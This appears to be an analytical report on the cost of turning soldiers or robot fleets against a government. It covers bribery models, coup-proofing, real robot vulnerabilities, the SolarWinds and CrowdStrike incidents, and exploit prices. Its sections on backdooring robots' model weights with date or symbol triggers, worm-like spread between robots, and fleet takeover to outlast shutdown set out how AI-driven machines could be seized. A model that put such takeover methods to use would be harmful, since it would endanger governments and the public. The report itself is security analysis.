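This is greatest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about $29,600. If the bribe is slightly higher, an officer at any cutoff would rather accept, so no pattern of refusals is stable and all three accept. The three bribes total about $89,000.

Applying their formula to larger groups, with the same spread of losses and a 60% majority, gives these costs:

| Officers | Votes needed | Cost of bribing only as many as needed | Cost of bribing everyone | Bribe per officer when everyone gets one |
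|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | $300,000 | $104,000 | $20,700 |
| 50 | 30 | $3 million | $344,000 | $6,900 |
| 500 | 300 | $30 million | $1.1 million | $2,200 |

Bribing a hundred times as many officers costs about ten times as much in total, because each is less likely to cast the deciding vote and so accepts a smaller bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the votes needed, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The number rises as the members' losses vary more, and when they vary as widely as they do here, bribing everyone is cheapest for a committee of any size. Requiring unanimity removes the saving, because every member is then certain to be decisive and the briber must offer each the maximum.

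### How much a garrison resembles a committee

These results depend on a loss that everyone suffers together, and they weaken once the state punishes people for their individual actions. Dal Bó adds a personal loss that a member suffers for siding with the briber, whatever the committee decides. Suppose the five officers would each pay $80,000 to avoid the punishment for voting to open the gate. The besieger now has to pay each of them $80,000, or $400,000 in total. Pivotal offers still spare the besieger from compensating officers for the shared loss, but not for the personal one, so the total grows with the number of officers. For 500 officers, it is $40 million.

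Dismissal, prison and shame, which set the lowest acceptable bribe in the earlier calculation, fall mostly on the individual. An army that catches and punishes individuals can therefore make mass bribery expensive again. Punishing the whole garrison for losing the fortress does not help, because it only increases the shared loss. In a working-paper version from 2000, Dal Bó gives the example of a president who threatens to fire regulators if they approve a bad project. The threat raises the price of bribing a lone regulator by the value of the job, but it does nothing to prevent the capture of a committee.

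Officers can also protect themselves by acting together, but in Dal Bó's model a promise to refuse is not enough, because each officer still gains $100 by breaking it. They need a pact with penalties, such as an agreement that anyone who votes to open must pay the others more than the bribe, or a rule that lets any member demand a unanimous vote. A gate with five locks and a different officer holding each key has much the same effect as that rule. Talking helps more in Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model, where refusing is in each officer's interest as long as each believes the others will refuse too.

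The $500 plan works only if the officers believe the besieger would keep the promise, which would have meant paying $300,300 if only three of them had voted to open. Dal Bó considers a committee of three that ignores any set of promises adding up to more than the briber stands to gain. The briber can still win for almost nothing if the offers are public and the gain exceeds the combined losses of some pair of members, because the committee can then see that the briber could afford to pay a majority.

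Officers may well believe that a plotter about to seize a national treasury can pay them, but convincing them that he will is harder. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps promises, and suggests that a corporation might do so because it will deal with many committees over the years. A plotter usually expects to stage only one coup, so he has less reason to keep his word. He could also deny that an officer's action had been decisive, and no officer could easily prove otherwise.

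That problem is worse in a garrison than in a legislature, because soldiers rarely vote on whether to fight. No rule fixes how many must stand aside for the garrison to fall, and they don't all choose at the same time. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also require offers to be announced publicly, which a foreign enemy can do but a plotter inside the army can't. The closest match is probably a meeting of senior officers deciding whether to back a coup.

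Rasmusen and Ramseyer's argument also applies without a formal vote, and they use it to describe a dictator whose generals all want him gone. Each general knows that if he defects alone, he will lose his privileges or his life and the dictator will stay in power. If the generals can't easily communicate, the dictator can buy their obedience cheaply. Here the bribes protect the ruler, but a plotter could use the same expectations against him.

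### Joining the side that will win

The threat of individual punishment deters soldiers only while they expect the state to survive and carry it out. Once they expect the plotter to win, the danger shifts from joining him to resisting him. Singh's *Seizing Power* explains coups this way, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on data from 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is to do what the others do. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a battalion commander does best to back the coup if the other battalions back it, and to stay loyal if they stay loyal.

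This makes public announcements unusually valuable. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh borrows from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A private message persuades one commander that the plotters are winning, but he still doesn't know what the others believe. A broadcast on national radio reaches all of them, and each can assume that the others are listening. A plotter might therefore gain more from seizing a transmitter than from spending the same effort on ten more bribes.

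The result can be a *cascade*, a run of defections in which each makes the next more likely. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model of this kind in 1978 to explain how riots spread. In an army of ten battalions, for example, one might rebel unprompted, another after seeing one battalion rebel, another after seeing two, and so on up to a battalion that waits for nine. The first rebellion would then set off all the others. But if the battalion that waits for one rebellion waited for two instead, no battalion would follow the first and the coup would fail, even though the army would be almost exactly as discontented.

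In that second army, a plotter who bribes one of the battalions waiting for two will bring over all the rest, so one bribe turns nine battalions. The plotter will struggle to know which battalion to bribe, because commanders have good reason to hide how close they are to rebelling. The government can use the same mechanism by persuading a few waverers to declare their loyalty publicly.

Singh finds a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to look as if they have already won. It is harder to show that appearances cause success, since plotters who really control the capital will also look as though they do. The Strategy Bridge's critical review, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a coup that Singh uses to support the theory, although by Singh's own account it failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. The reviewer thinks loyalty mattered more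 there than messaging. Coups led by lower ranks usually fail, which Singh attributes to the plotters' difficulty in convincing anyone they can carry the coup through. The reviewer doubts this explanation too, and it may matter just as much that junior officers command fewer troops.

The fall of Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, looks much like a cascade. In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters attacked it, while the government had tens of thousands of soldiers and police there on paper. Far fewer were present, because many soldiers had been giving their officers part of their pay for permission to stay at home. Later that year Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that the army had 50,000 such "ghost soldiers" on its payroll nationwide. The attackers themselves do not seem to have bribed the garrison. Senior generals left the fighting on the night of 9 June, the remaining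 troops took this as a signal to flee, and the city fell the next day.

Syria's army collapsed on a larger scale. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, took most of Aleppo within a few days and entered Damascus on 8 December. On 4 December, President Bashar al-Assad had ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. By Becker and Stigler's reasoning, a rise should make soldiers harder to turn because they have more to lose, but only if they expect the government to survive long enough to pay them. The rebels may have bought some commanders, but bribes could hardly explain why soldiers across the country abandoned their posts within days, often without a fight. Most of those soldiers went home without anyone having to bribe them.

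Afghanistan's army fell apart in August 2021 partly because some local units accepted money to surrender, which the Taliban had been offering for more than a year. Many others gave up as they watched provincial capitals fall.

### Raising the price by dividing the forces

A ruler who fears that one general could turn the whole army against him can build a second army. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. In the late 1990s Iraq had 18 regular divisions, six Republican Guard divisions, and several brigades of special guards and special forces. Saudi Arabia's National Guard had eight brigades, as many as the regular army's armoured and mechanised brigades combined. These parallel forces reported to the ruler through their own chain of command, so a bribed defence minister could not order them to stand aside.

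The second force only has to defeat whichever disloyal units get near the capital, not win a civil war. Saudi planners put the National Guard's main garrisons between the capital and the regular army, which they stationed near the borders. A plotter must then also bribe the guard's commanders or bring enough troops to beat the guard. Quinlivan adds that well-trained officers can work out how many units that would take, and that recruiting each additional unit requires more conversations that somebody might report.

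Rulers also choose guards who would be expensive to turn. Saddam Hussein filled the Republican Guard with men from his home town, Tikrit, and Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, relied on fellow Alawites, a religious minority that made up about 12% of Syrians. But a small group can supply only so many soldiers. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had served, Syria would have had 13.7 of them per 1,000 inhabitants. That might be enough to police the country, but a large field army would have had to include people the ruler trusted less.

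People who have committed crimes for the regime also have a reason to stay loyal to it. Members of Iraq's security services knew that a new government or an angry crowd might kill them, so changing sides was not safe. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. People in that position have little reason to join a cascade of defections, because the winning side may not accept them.

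Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and Hafez al-Assad then held power until his death in 2000. But his methods weren't the only way he differed from his predecessors, and three surviving regimes can't show how often the same methods failed elsewhere.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, gathered data on the security forces of 110 countries over 50 years to find out. *6+1 Questions* (2021) explains that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance by keeping some armed forces outside the military's command. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), concludes from 16 case studies that this works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for the plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard can expect the new rulers to disband it, so it has a reason to fight even when the coup appears to be winning.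 In the ten-battalion example, such a guard would be an extra battalion that refuses to join however many others do.

Counterbalancing has other drawbacks for the ruler. Soldiers resent rivals who get better pay and newer weapons, and De Bruin finds that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. That increase is statistically significant for new militias and intelligence services but not for presidential guards or militarised police, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, since rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to create new forces.

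If a coup begins, rival armed forces also make it more likely to grow into a civil war. The review contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to war. Forces that are ready to resist help defeat a coup, but their resistance can also prolong the fighting.

Some researchers doubt that coup-proofing helps rulers much. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated methods keep rulers in office longer but that the risk of a coup remains high throughout. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best protection depends on whether the plotters are elite or lower-ranking officers, so a ruler who guards against generals may still be vulnerable to colonels.

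Dividing an army also makes it worse at fighting other armies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria, according to Quinlivan, gave them to the Republican Guard and to divisions in reserve, while its leading divisions attacked with older equipment. The guard then lost many of its T-62s in an isolated attack on the third day. Iraq had trouble coordinating its forces. Its chief of staff later said the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

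All this takes a great deal of money, which Saudi Arabia and Iraq got from oil. Syria had less money and rewarded its security officials partly by letting them profit from smuggling and import licences. A regime that pays its guards this way has to keep paying them, while a plotter needs to outbid it only once.

When the rebels advanced in 2024, Bashar al-Assad's Republican Guard and several competing intelligence agencies dissolved along with the regular army. Separate commands had kept any one general from handing over the whole force, but all the units depended on the same belief that the regime would last. Human enforcers are therefore not independent of one another either. The earlier formula, in which each soldier costs the same however many the plotter wants, holds only when soldiers decide without regard to what the others will do.

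## How one compromise reaches a whole fleet

If a fleet of robots changes sides together, the cause is something the machines share, not robots copying one another. A *control point* is a shared resource whose compromise affects many machines, such as the server that relays orders, the channel that delivers updates, the key used to sign updates so that the robots accept them, or the model weights that every robot carries. A flaw in software that all the robots run can have much the same effect, although the attacker then has to reach the robots themselves.

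Attackers don't always gain control. Some can only see the machines' cameras, maps and positions, which would show a plotter where the patrols are. Others can only disable machines. A flaw also tends to expose far more machines than anyone has commanded through it, and headlines usually give the larger number.

### The server that passes on orders

A robot vacuum cleaner and the phone app that controls it usually each keep a connection open to the manufacturer's server, which passes messages between them. Many household devices use a messaging standard called MQTT, in which every message has an address called a topic, and a device receives the messages sent to the topics it subscribes to. The server has to check that a device is genuine when it connects, and that the device is allowed to use the topics it asks for. If the server skips the check on topics, any customer can read everyone else's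 messages, and perhaps send commands to their devices too.

The Chinese drone maker DJI left out that check for its Romo robot vacuum (DroneXL, 2026). In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his own Romo with a games controller, extracted the token that identified him to DJI's servers as its owner. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

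Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints a Verge reporter's eyewitness account of a demonstration by Azdoufal. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Using the serial number of a Romo that the reporter's colleague was reviewing, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the house.

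Azdoufal couldn't drive that robot or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked this kind of access. He said he had been able to do both earlier and had tested it with a friend. The reporter saw proof that he could monitor robots in thousands of homes, but the only evidence that he could control other people's robots is his account of that one test. Nobody tried it on the rest, though the same access would likely have worked because the servers didn't distinguish between them.

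DJI told Popular Science that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). The first update missed some servers, so the demonstration still worked on the 10th. By the next morning Azdoufal had lost access to every robot, including his own. DJI also pointed out that it had always encrypted the connections, but encryption only keeps outsiders from reading messages on the way to the server, and Azdoufal had logged in as a customer.

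The flaw in Shark's vacuums exposed many more machines and gave deeper control. Each Shark vacuum carries a digital certificate that proves its identity to Amazon's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. Shark's rules were so loose that an attacker with one vacuum's certificate could put commands in the inboxes of others. The attacker needed physical access to one vacuum to extract its certificate, but could do everything after that remotely.

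A researcher who calls himself tokay0 spent 24 hours watching one of the regions into which Amazon divides its data centres. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices replied in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* emphasises that he observed these devices responding and did not compromise them. He tested control only on vacuums he had bought. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that there were two, and that the certificate from one let him command the other.

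The commands ran with the highest privileges on each vacuum, so in principle an attacker could have installed his own software on it. But a certificate worked only within its own region. Amazon had 39 regions at the time, and an attacker would have needed another certificate to reach vacuums in a different one. Amazon did not create the regions for this purpose, but they limited how many vacuums an attacker could reach with a single certificate.

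Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged the report on 12 March. It later promised a completion date by 10 July and missed it. Tokay0 published his findings on 13 July, and according to him the company fixed the flaw on 20 July, 141 days after the report. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw in the meantime.

Orders sent through a command server arrive within seconds and can reach every connected machine. The owner can withdraw an intruder's access almost as fast, because the access rules are stored on the server. DJI and SharkNinja both fixed their security flaws without asking customers to install anything. But neither company had lost control of its servers, and an attacker who seized the server could lock the owner out. Correcting the server's rules also would not remove new software that an attacker had already installed on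 the robots.

### Updates and the key that signs them

To turn a well-designed fleet this way, an attacker needs both a stolen signing key, to produce an update that the robots will accept, and control of the update server, to deliver it. Otherwise, the attacker needs a way to insert altered code before the maker signs it.

A missing signature check exposes a whole fleet only if an attacker can reach all of it. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists seven models or series of robot vacuum that downloaded code without verifying it, which meant an attacker could send them malicious updates. The weakness was in the Wi-Fi link between each vacuum and its base station, so an attacker would apparently have had to exploit it one home at a time, even though all the vacuums listed had the same flaw.

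In the best-known attack on an update channel, the intruders obtained a valid signature without stealing the signing key. SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence broke into the system that turns the company's source code into finished software and used it to add a backdoor to Orion. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and, from March 2020, sent it out as a routine update.

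SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised update. The program hidden in it stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted a server that the intruders ran. The intruders picked the organisations that interested them and did little or nothing with the rest. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they had exploited, or roughly 0.6% of the installations.

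Part of the gap between 18,000 and 110 exists because using each entrance takes work. Every organisation has a different network, and somebody has to explore it, find the valuable files and copy them out unnoticed. This fits Herley's point that an attacker must also put work into using what an attack gains. The intruders also wanted to stay hidden, and each additional victim raised the risk of discovery.

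A plotter with 10,000 identical robots would face less of this. A command that works on one would probably work on all of them, and once the coup has begun, the plotter has no reason to hold back to stay secret. The 0.6% figure is therefore a poor predictor of the share of a robot fleet an intruder could use. It does show that counting the machines that installed a bad update can overstate the update's effects more than a hundredfold.

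An accident at CrowdStrike shows how fast an update can spread when nobody selects which machines receive it. CrowdStrike sells security software used by many large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty data file that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

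The file really came from CrowdStrike, so checking its source would not have helped. Withdrawing it protected the computers that had not yet loaded it, but many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to restart them and delete the file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

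Machines are easier to disable than to take over, because a random mistake can disable millions of computers but won't put them under someone else's control. The effect of disabling them also seems to last longer. A crashed robot can't receive the update that would repair it, whereas a hijacked robot must stay connected to receive new orders, and its owner may be able to use the same connection to regain control.

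Some update channels are slower than CrowdStrike's. Bash is the program that interprets typed commands on many Linux computers. In October 2026, rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026) described in *Securing Internet-Critical Software* how they had broken into GNU Savannah, the site that hosts Bash's source code, and gained the power to alter the program. They reported the flaw and helped the Free Software Foundation fix 26 vulnerabilities in the site.

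In theory they could have reached an enormous number of computers, but they didn't use that access on any. Even an attacker with worse intentions would have had to wait, because most computers don't fetch Bash from Savannah. The groups that assemble Linux systems collect new versions on their own schedules, then build and sign their own packages, so altered code could take months to arrive and somebody might notice it on the way. A robot maker that sends updates straight to its machines removes that delay, both for itself and for anyone who breaks in. It can restore some of the delay by updating a few machines first.

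### Changing the weights

A thief who steals a robot's weights gets a copy to experiment on, and can try millions of inputs in private until one fools the model. The theft alone does not give the thief command of any robot. To turn the robots, an attacker has to change the weights they are running, either by altering the file before the maker copies it onto the machines or by sending out a replacement, most likely through the update channel.

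An intruder with full control of one robot can change its model weights. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who broke into the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. He said an intruder could replace the onboard image-recognition models or plant a backdoor in them, tamper with the robot's movement, and switch off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds, so switching off collision detection is dangerous by itself. But changing one robot this way leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

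An attacker gains more by changing the master copy of the weights than by adding a few lines to the robots' ordinary code, because weights are much harder to inspect. A programmer reading the code may spot an instruction that doesn't belong, but nobody can read a hidden instruction off a list of billions of numbers, and testers will trigger it only if they happen to try the right input.

The attacker's choice of trigger then determines how many robots turn at once. If the hidden instruction takes effect on a certain date, every robot with a working clock can act on it at the same time without receiving a message. If the trigger is a spoken phrase or a painted symbol, the attacker has to present it to each robot, and robots elsewhere in the city carry on as before. The instruction may also fail some of the time. If each of 10,000 robots responds with probability 60%, about 6,000 turn, and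 the attacker still has to deal with about 4,000 that obey the state.

The compromise does not affect robots that have not yet received the altered weights or that run a different model. A commander who discovers the tampering can restore the earlier weights if someone kept a copy and the robots still accept updates. There seems to be no public case of anyone turning a working robot fleet by altering its weights, so all of this is inferred from how the machines work.

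### The same flaw in every robot

An attacker can also exploit a flaw that all the robots share, without going through a central system. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records one such flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. They shared it because they ran common firmware, the basic software built into a device. A nearby attacker could take over a robot completely through its Bluetooth connection.

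Even when every robot in a fleet has the same flaw, an attacker may have to reach them one by one. If the attack works only within Bluetooth range, the attacker has to get near every robot, much as a briber has to meet every soldier, although the attack is sure to work on each robot. The attacker can avoid this if a captured robot can pass on the attack. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the 2025 flaw, thought it could spread this way, with each captured robot looking for others in range and taking them over.

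Laflamme made a similar claim about the G1 in August 2026 and tested it, though only on two robots in one room. His attack got into the research version, the G1 EDU, over Bluetooth without a password. It needed each robot's own secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account because it did not check who owned the robot. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

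How far such an attack would spread depends mostly on how close together the robots are. Suppose that 200 of them charge overnight in one hall, and that a captured robot needs ten minutes to capture another. The number captured doubles every ten minutes, so the attack could reach all 200 in about 80 minutes. If the same robots are on patrol half a kilometre apart, the first one captures none of the others. In general, if a captured robot comes within range of c others, and a share s of those still have the flaw, it can capture about cs of them. The spread dies out when cs is below one. With four robots in range, the owner has to repair more than three-quarters of the fleet to stop it. These figures are invented, since real ones can't be estimated from two robots in a room.

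The robot-to-robot attack depended on keys from Unitree's central cloud service, which turned out to be the easiest place to stop it. In July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem, Unitree began checking that an account owned a robot before releasing its key. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The check stopped the spread that Laflamme had demonstrated, even on robots with the old firmware. New firmware followed on 1 September and reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

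Differences between software versions can also hinder an attacker, though perhaps only briefly. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes Laflamme's earlier work with a partner on the Go2 robot dog. Unitree asked them to try their attack on a newer version of the software, and it failed, but that same day they found another way to reach the same vulnerable code. Unitree released a patch for this second route almost four months after the pair first made contact. One of the two flaws will probably remain in the educational version, because its users need the access that the flaw exploits.

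Robots that run the same AI model can also share a flaw that people can exploit without breaking into any system. Someone might discover a printed pattern that keeps a robot's vision system from recognising a person, and anyone could then print and wear it. Robots with the same weights would probably all fail to recognise the wearers. By the definition used here, this partly disables the robots but does not give anyone command of them, though it could still be very useful to 60 people approaching a palace.

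### Robots that an attacker must take one by one

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, describes three serious flaws in the robot. The first let anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The second let an intruder join a session unnoticed while the operator was working. The third let an intruder on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

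An attacker who did all this would have turned the robot fully, and more thoroughly than Azdoufal turned any vacuum. But the attacker has to get onto that robot's own network. The next Vision 60 has its own network, perhaps in another country, so the attacker would have to start again and turn the robots one at a time, as with bribing soldiers.

That contrast is slightly overstated. Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported that an older version of the robot neither encrypted its commands nor checked who sent them. An attacker who captured some genuine traffic could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. Operators can connect to the robot over the mobile phone network as well as by Wi-Fi, so the attacker might not have to be nearby. The advisory also reports login details inside the operator's app, presumably the same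 in every copy. But it describes no server through which an attacker could command all the robots together.

INCIBE reported no fix for the flaws in either advisory and no known attacks that used them. Most robot flaws probably resemble these more than the one in Shark's vacuums. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises a database that security researchers opened in December 2026. Of its 255 entries on robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or a mistake by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. Those numbers suggest that robots are easy to break into, but they don't show how many robots an attacker would gain from one break-in, which depends on what the robots share.

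### How long an attacker keeps control

| Case | What failed | Reach on paper | Reach in use | Time until someone closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Update channel | Up to 18,000 organisations | About 110 organisations exploited | About nine months, unnoticed for nearly all of it |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | Update channel | Windows computers running the software | About 8.5 million disabled, none turned | 78 minutes, then days of repairs |
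| DJI Romo, 2026 | Command server | About 7,000 vacuums | The finder's own and a friend's, by his account | About two weeks after DJI says it noticed |
| Shark, 2026 | Command server | Up to 673,816 vacuums in one region | Two, both the researcher's | 141 days after the report |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Shared flaw and a cloud service | Unpatched robots within Bluetooth range of one another | Two, in one room | About two months after the report for the cloud service |
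| Vision 60, 2026 | Each robot's own network | One robot at a time | None known outside research | No fix reported |

The times in the last column measure different things. For the vacuums and the G1, they run from the day somebody noticed the flaw to the day the maker fixed it. Nobody knows how long each flaw had existed before that, and an attacker who found one first could have kept it secret. Only the SolarWinds figure measures how long hostile intruders kept their access.

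They lasted until December 2020, when FireEye, a security company, discovered the hidden entrance while investigating a break-in on its own network. Within days Microsoft, FireEye and others had taken over the internet address the hidden program reported to, and used it to switch the program off. Where the intruders had already installed other tools, victims had to look for those separately.

The intruders kept their access to government networks for nine months by doing nothing visible. A plotter could prepare just as quietly, and a backdoor in a fleet might go undetected for years. Once robots change sides in the street, the compromise is obvious within minutes, and the outcome depends on how long the lawful commander takes to regain control of them or shut them down.

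CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, even though it had full control of its own systems and every reason to act quickly. A government whose robots had just surrounded its ministers would be working under worse conditions, possibly without access to the update server. It could shut down the mobile networks to block the plotter's orders, but that would not stop robots able to act without further orders. A plotter who expects a shutdown therefore has reason to alter the robots' software, so that they carry their instructions with them, rather than hijack a command server.

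A coup may need only an hour or two of control if the soldiers and officials who are still loyal conclude in that time that it has succeeded. If they wait to see whether the robots stay under the plotter's control, he has to hold the fleet for days against engineers who know it better than he does. The cases in the table don't show whether a plotter could do that, because none involved an attacker and an owner openly fighting over the same machines.

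### Armed fleets

As of early December 2026, no publicly known attack had turned a fleet of armed machines. Over the preceding year, researchers hacked vacuum cleaners, humanoids and military robot dogs, but all of these robots either belonged to the researchers or stayed with their owners.

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles that each carried a heavy machine gun. Ukraine's use of ground vehicles to hold and retake positions had accelerated over the previous six months. But people steered these machines remotely, and an operator whose vehicle stops responding or turns its gun the wrong way will notice immediately and can warn the others.

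The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that armed fleets are hard to turn. Few of them yet depend on a single model or server as the Romo did, so attackers have had few such targets. An army that briefly lost control of its robots would also have good reason to keep it secret, and an intruder who had found a way in might be saving it for a war.

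## What a fleet-wide compromise costs

No published figure exists for the cost of turning an armed fleet, because no publicly known attack has done it. The $20 million in the earlier example was invented. Real figures exist only for parts of the job, such as finding a software flaw or bribing an employee, and most come from attacks on phones, companies and consumer robots.

### What attackers of different strengths can spend

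*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), ranks attackers on a scale of five levels. RAND's researchers worked it out with security and AI experts, 32 of whom they interviewed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same scale to the know-how behind AI models, and reproduce these definitions:

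| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
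| 5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets describe types of attacker, so estimating the cost of compromising a particular fleet requires judging which attackers its defences would stop. If a fleet could stop a criminal gang but not a standard state operation, compromising it would cost between $1 million and $10 million. For a fleet of 10,000 robots, that is $100 to $1,000 per robot, provided the first attempt succeeds. If only a top-priority state operation could succeed, the cost might be anything from $10 million to $1 billion, which is too wide a range to plan with.

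RAND does not estimate the probability that a whole operation succeeds, so its scale leaves q, the other half of the cost formula, unknown. The experts rated 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for feasibility against an average technology company with basic security. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remained. The strongest states can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so they can try again after a failure.

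The budgets leave out what an attacker already owns. At level 4, $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each, which covers little more than their pay. It doesn't cover the spy agency's hacking tools, intercepted cables or legal protection, and RAND warns that an attack costs such an agency far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A colonel plotting against his own government lacks these resources unless he can use the state's own spy agency, but he may already have a pass to the building that houses the robots' server.

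RAND considered only the theft of weights, whereas a plotter has to change them or take over some other control point. Tampering is harder than theft because the attacker needs permission to write to a system, not just read from it, and the change must go unnoticed until the day of the coup. But it is also easier in one respect, because it can involve altering only a line of code, while stealing the largest models' weights means moving terabytes of data, which a defender may notice.

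*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, does cover tampering. SL5 is RAND's highest security level, at which a system could plausibly stop most level 5 operations, RAND's top category of attack. The draft calls for AI companies to keep their most capable models on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the computers that hold the models' weights would run only tested and signed code, and two people would have to approve critical operations on the models. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

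Some of this takes years to build, and Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they say nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. A price of $1 billion is therefore a possible goal for defenders, and no robot maker has shown that it can reach it.

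The standard also protects the place where a company develops its models. Robots on patrol can't operate on a sealed network if they need to receive orders and updates. An attacker who finds the laboratory too well guarded can try the command server instead, so compromising the whole fleet costs only as much as compromising its cheapest control point.

### What buyers pay for a way in

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow. Brokers buy exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker and resell them, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles the brokers' public price lists as of early 2026 and compares them with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI runs. Software makers also pay people who report flaws, so they can fix them. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, for an attack that takes over a device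 without any action by its owner.

| Target | Sum | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5–7 million | Offer by Crowdfense, a broker | TrendAI |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | Offer by Crowdfense | TrendAI |
| Tesla's infotainment system | $100,000–200,000 | Contest prize | TrendAI |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Offer by Crowdfense | TrendAI |
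| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot | $6,700 | Bounties paid | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| Home security camera | $3,000–5,000 | Contest prize | TrendAI |

An advertised offer is weaker evidence of an exploit's price than a sale. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks leaked invoices and government disclosures well above price lists. One of its better-documented cases is the $900,000 paid to the company Azimuth for getting into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Listed prices can be misleadingly high or low. Krebs on Security (2026) found that two convicted felons ran a firm advertising million-dollar payouts. According to SecurityWeek, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits, and its chief executive suggested that rivals were paying more than their outdated lists showed.

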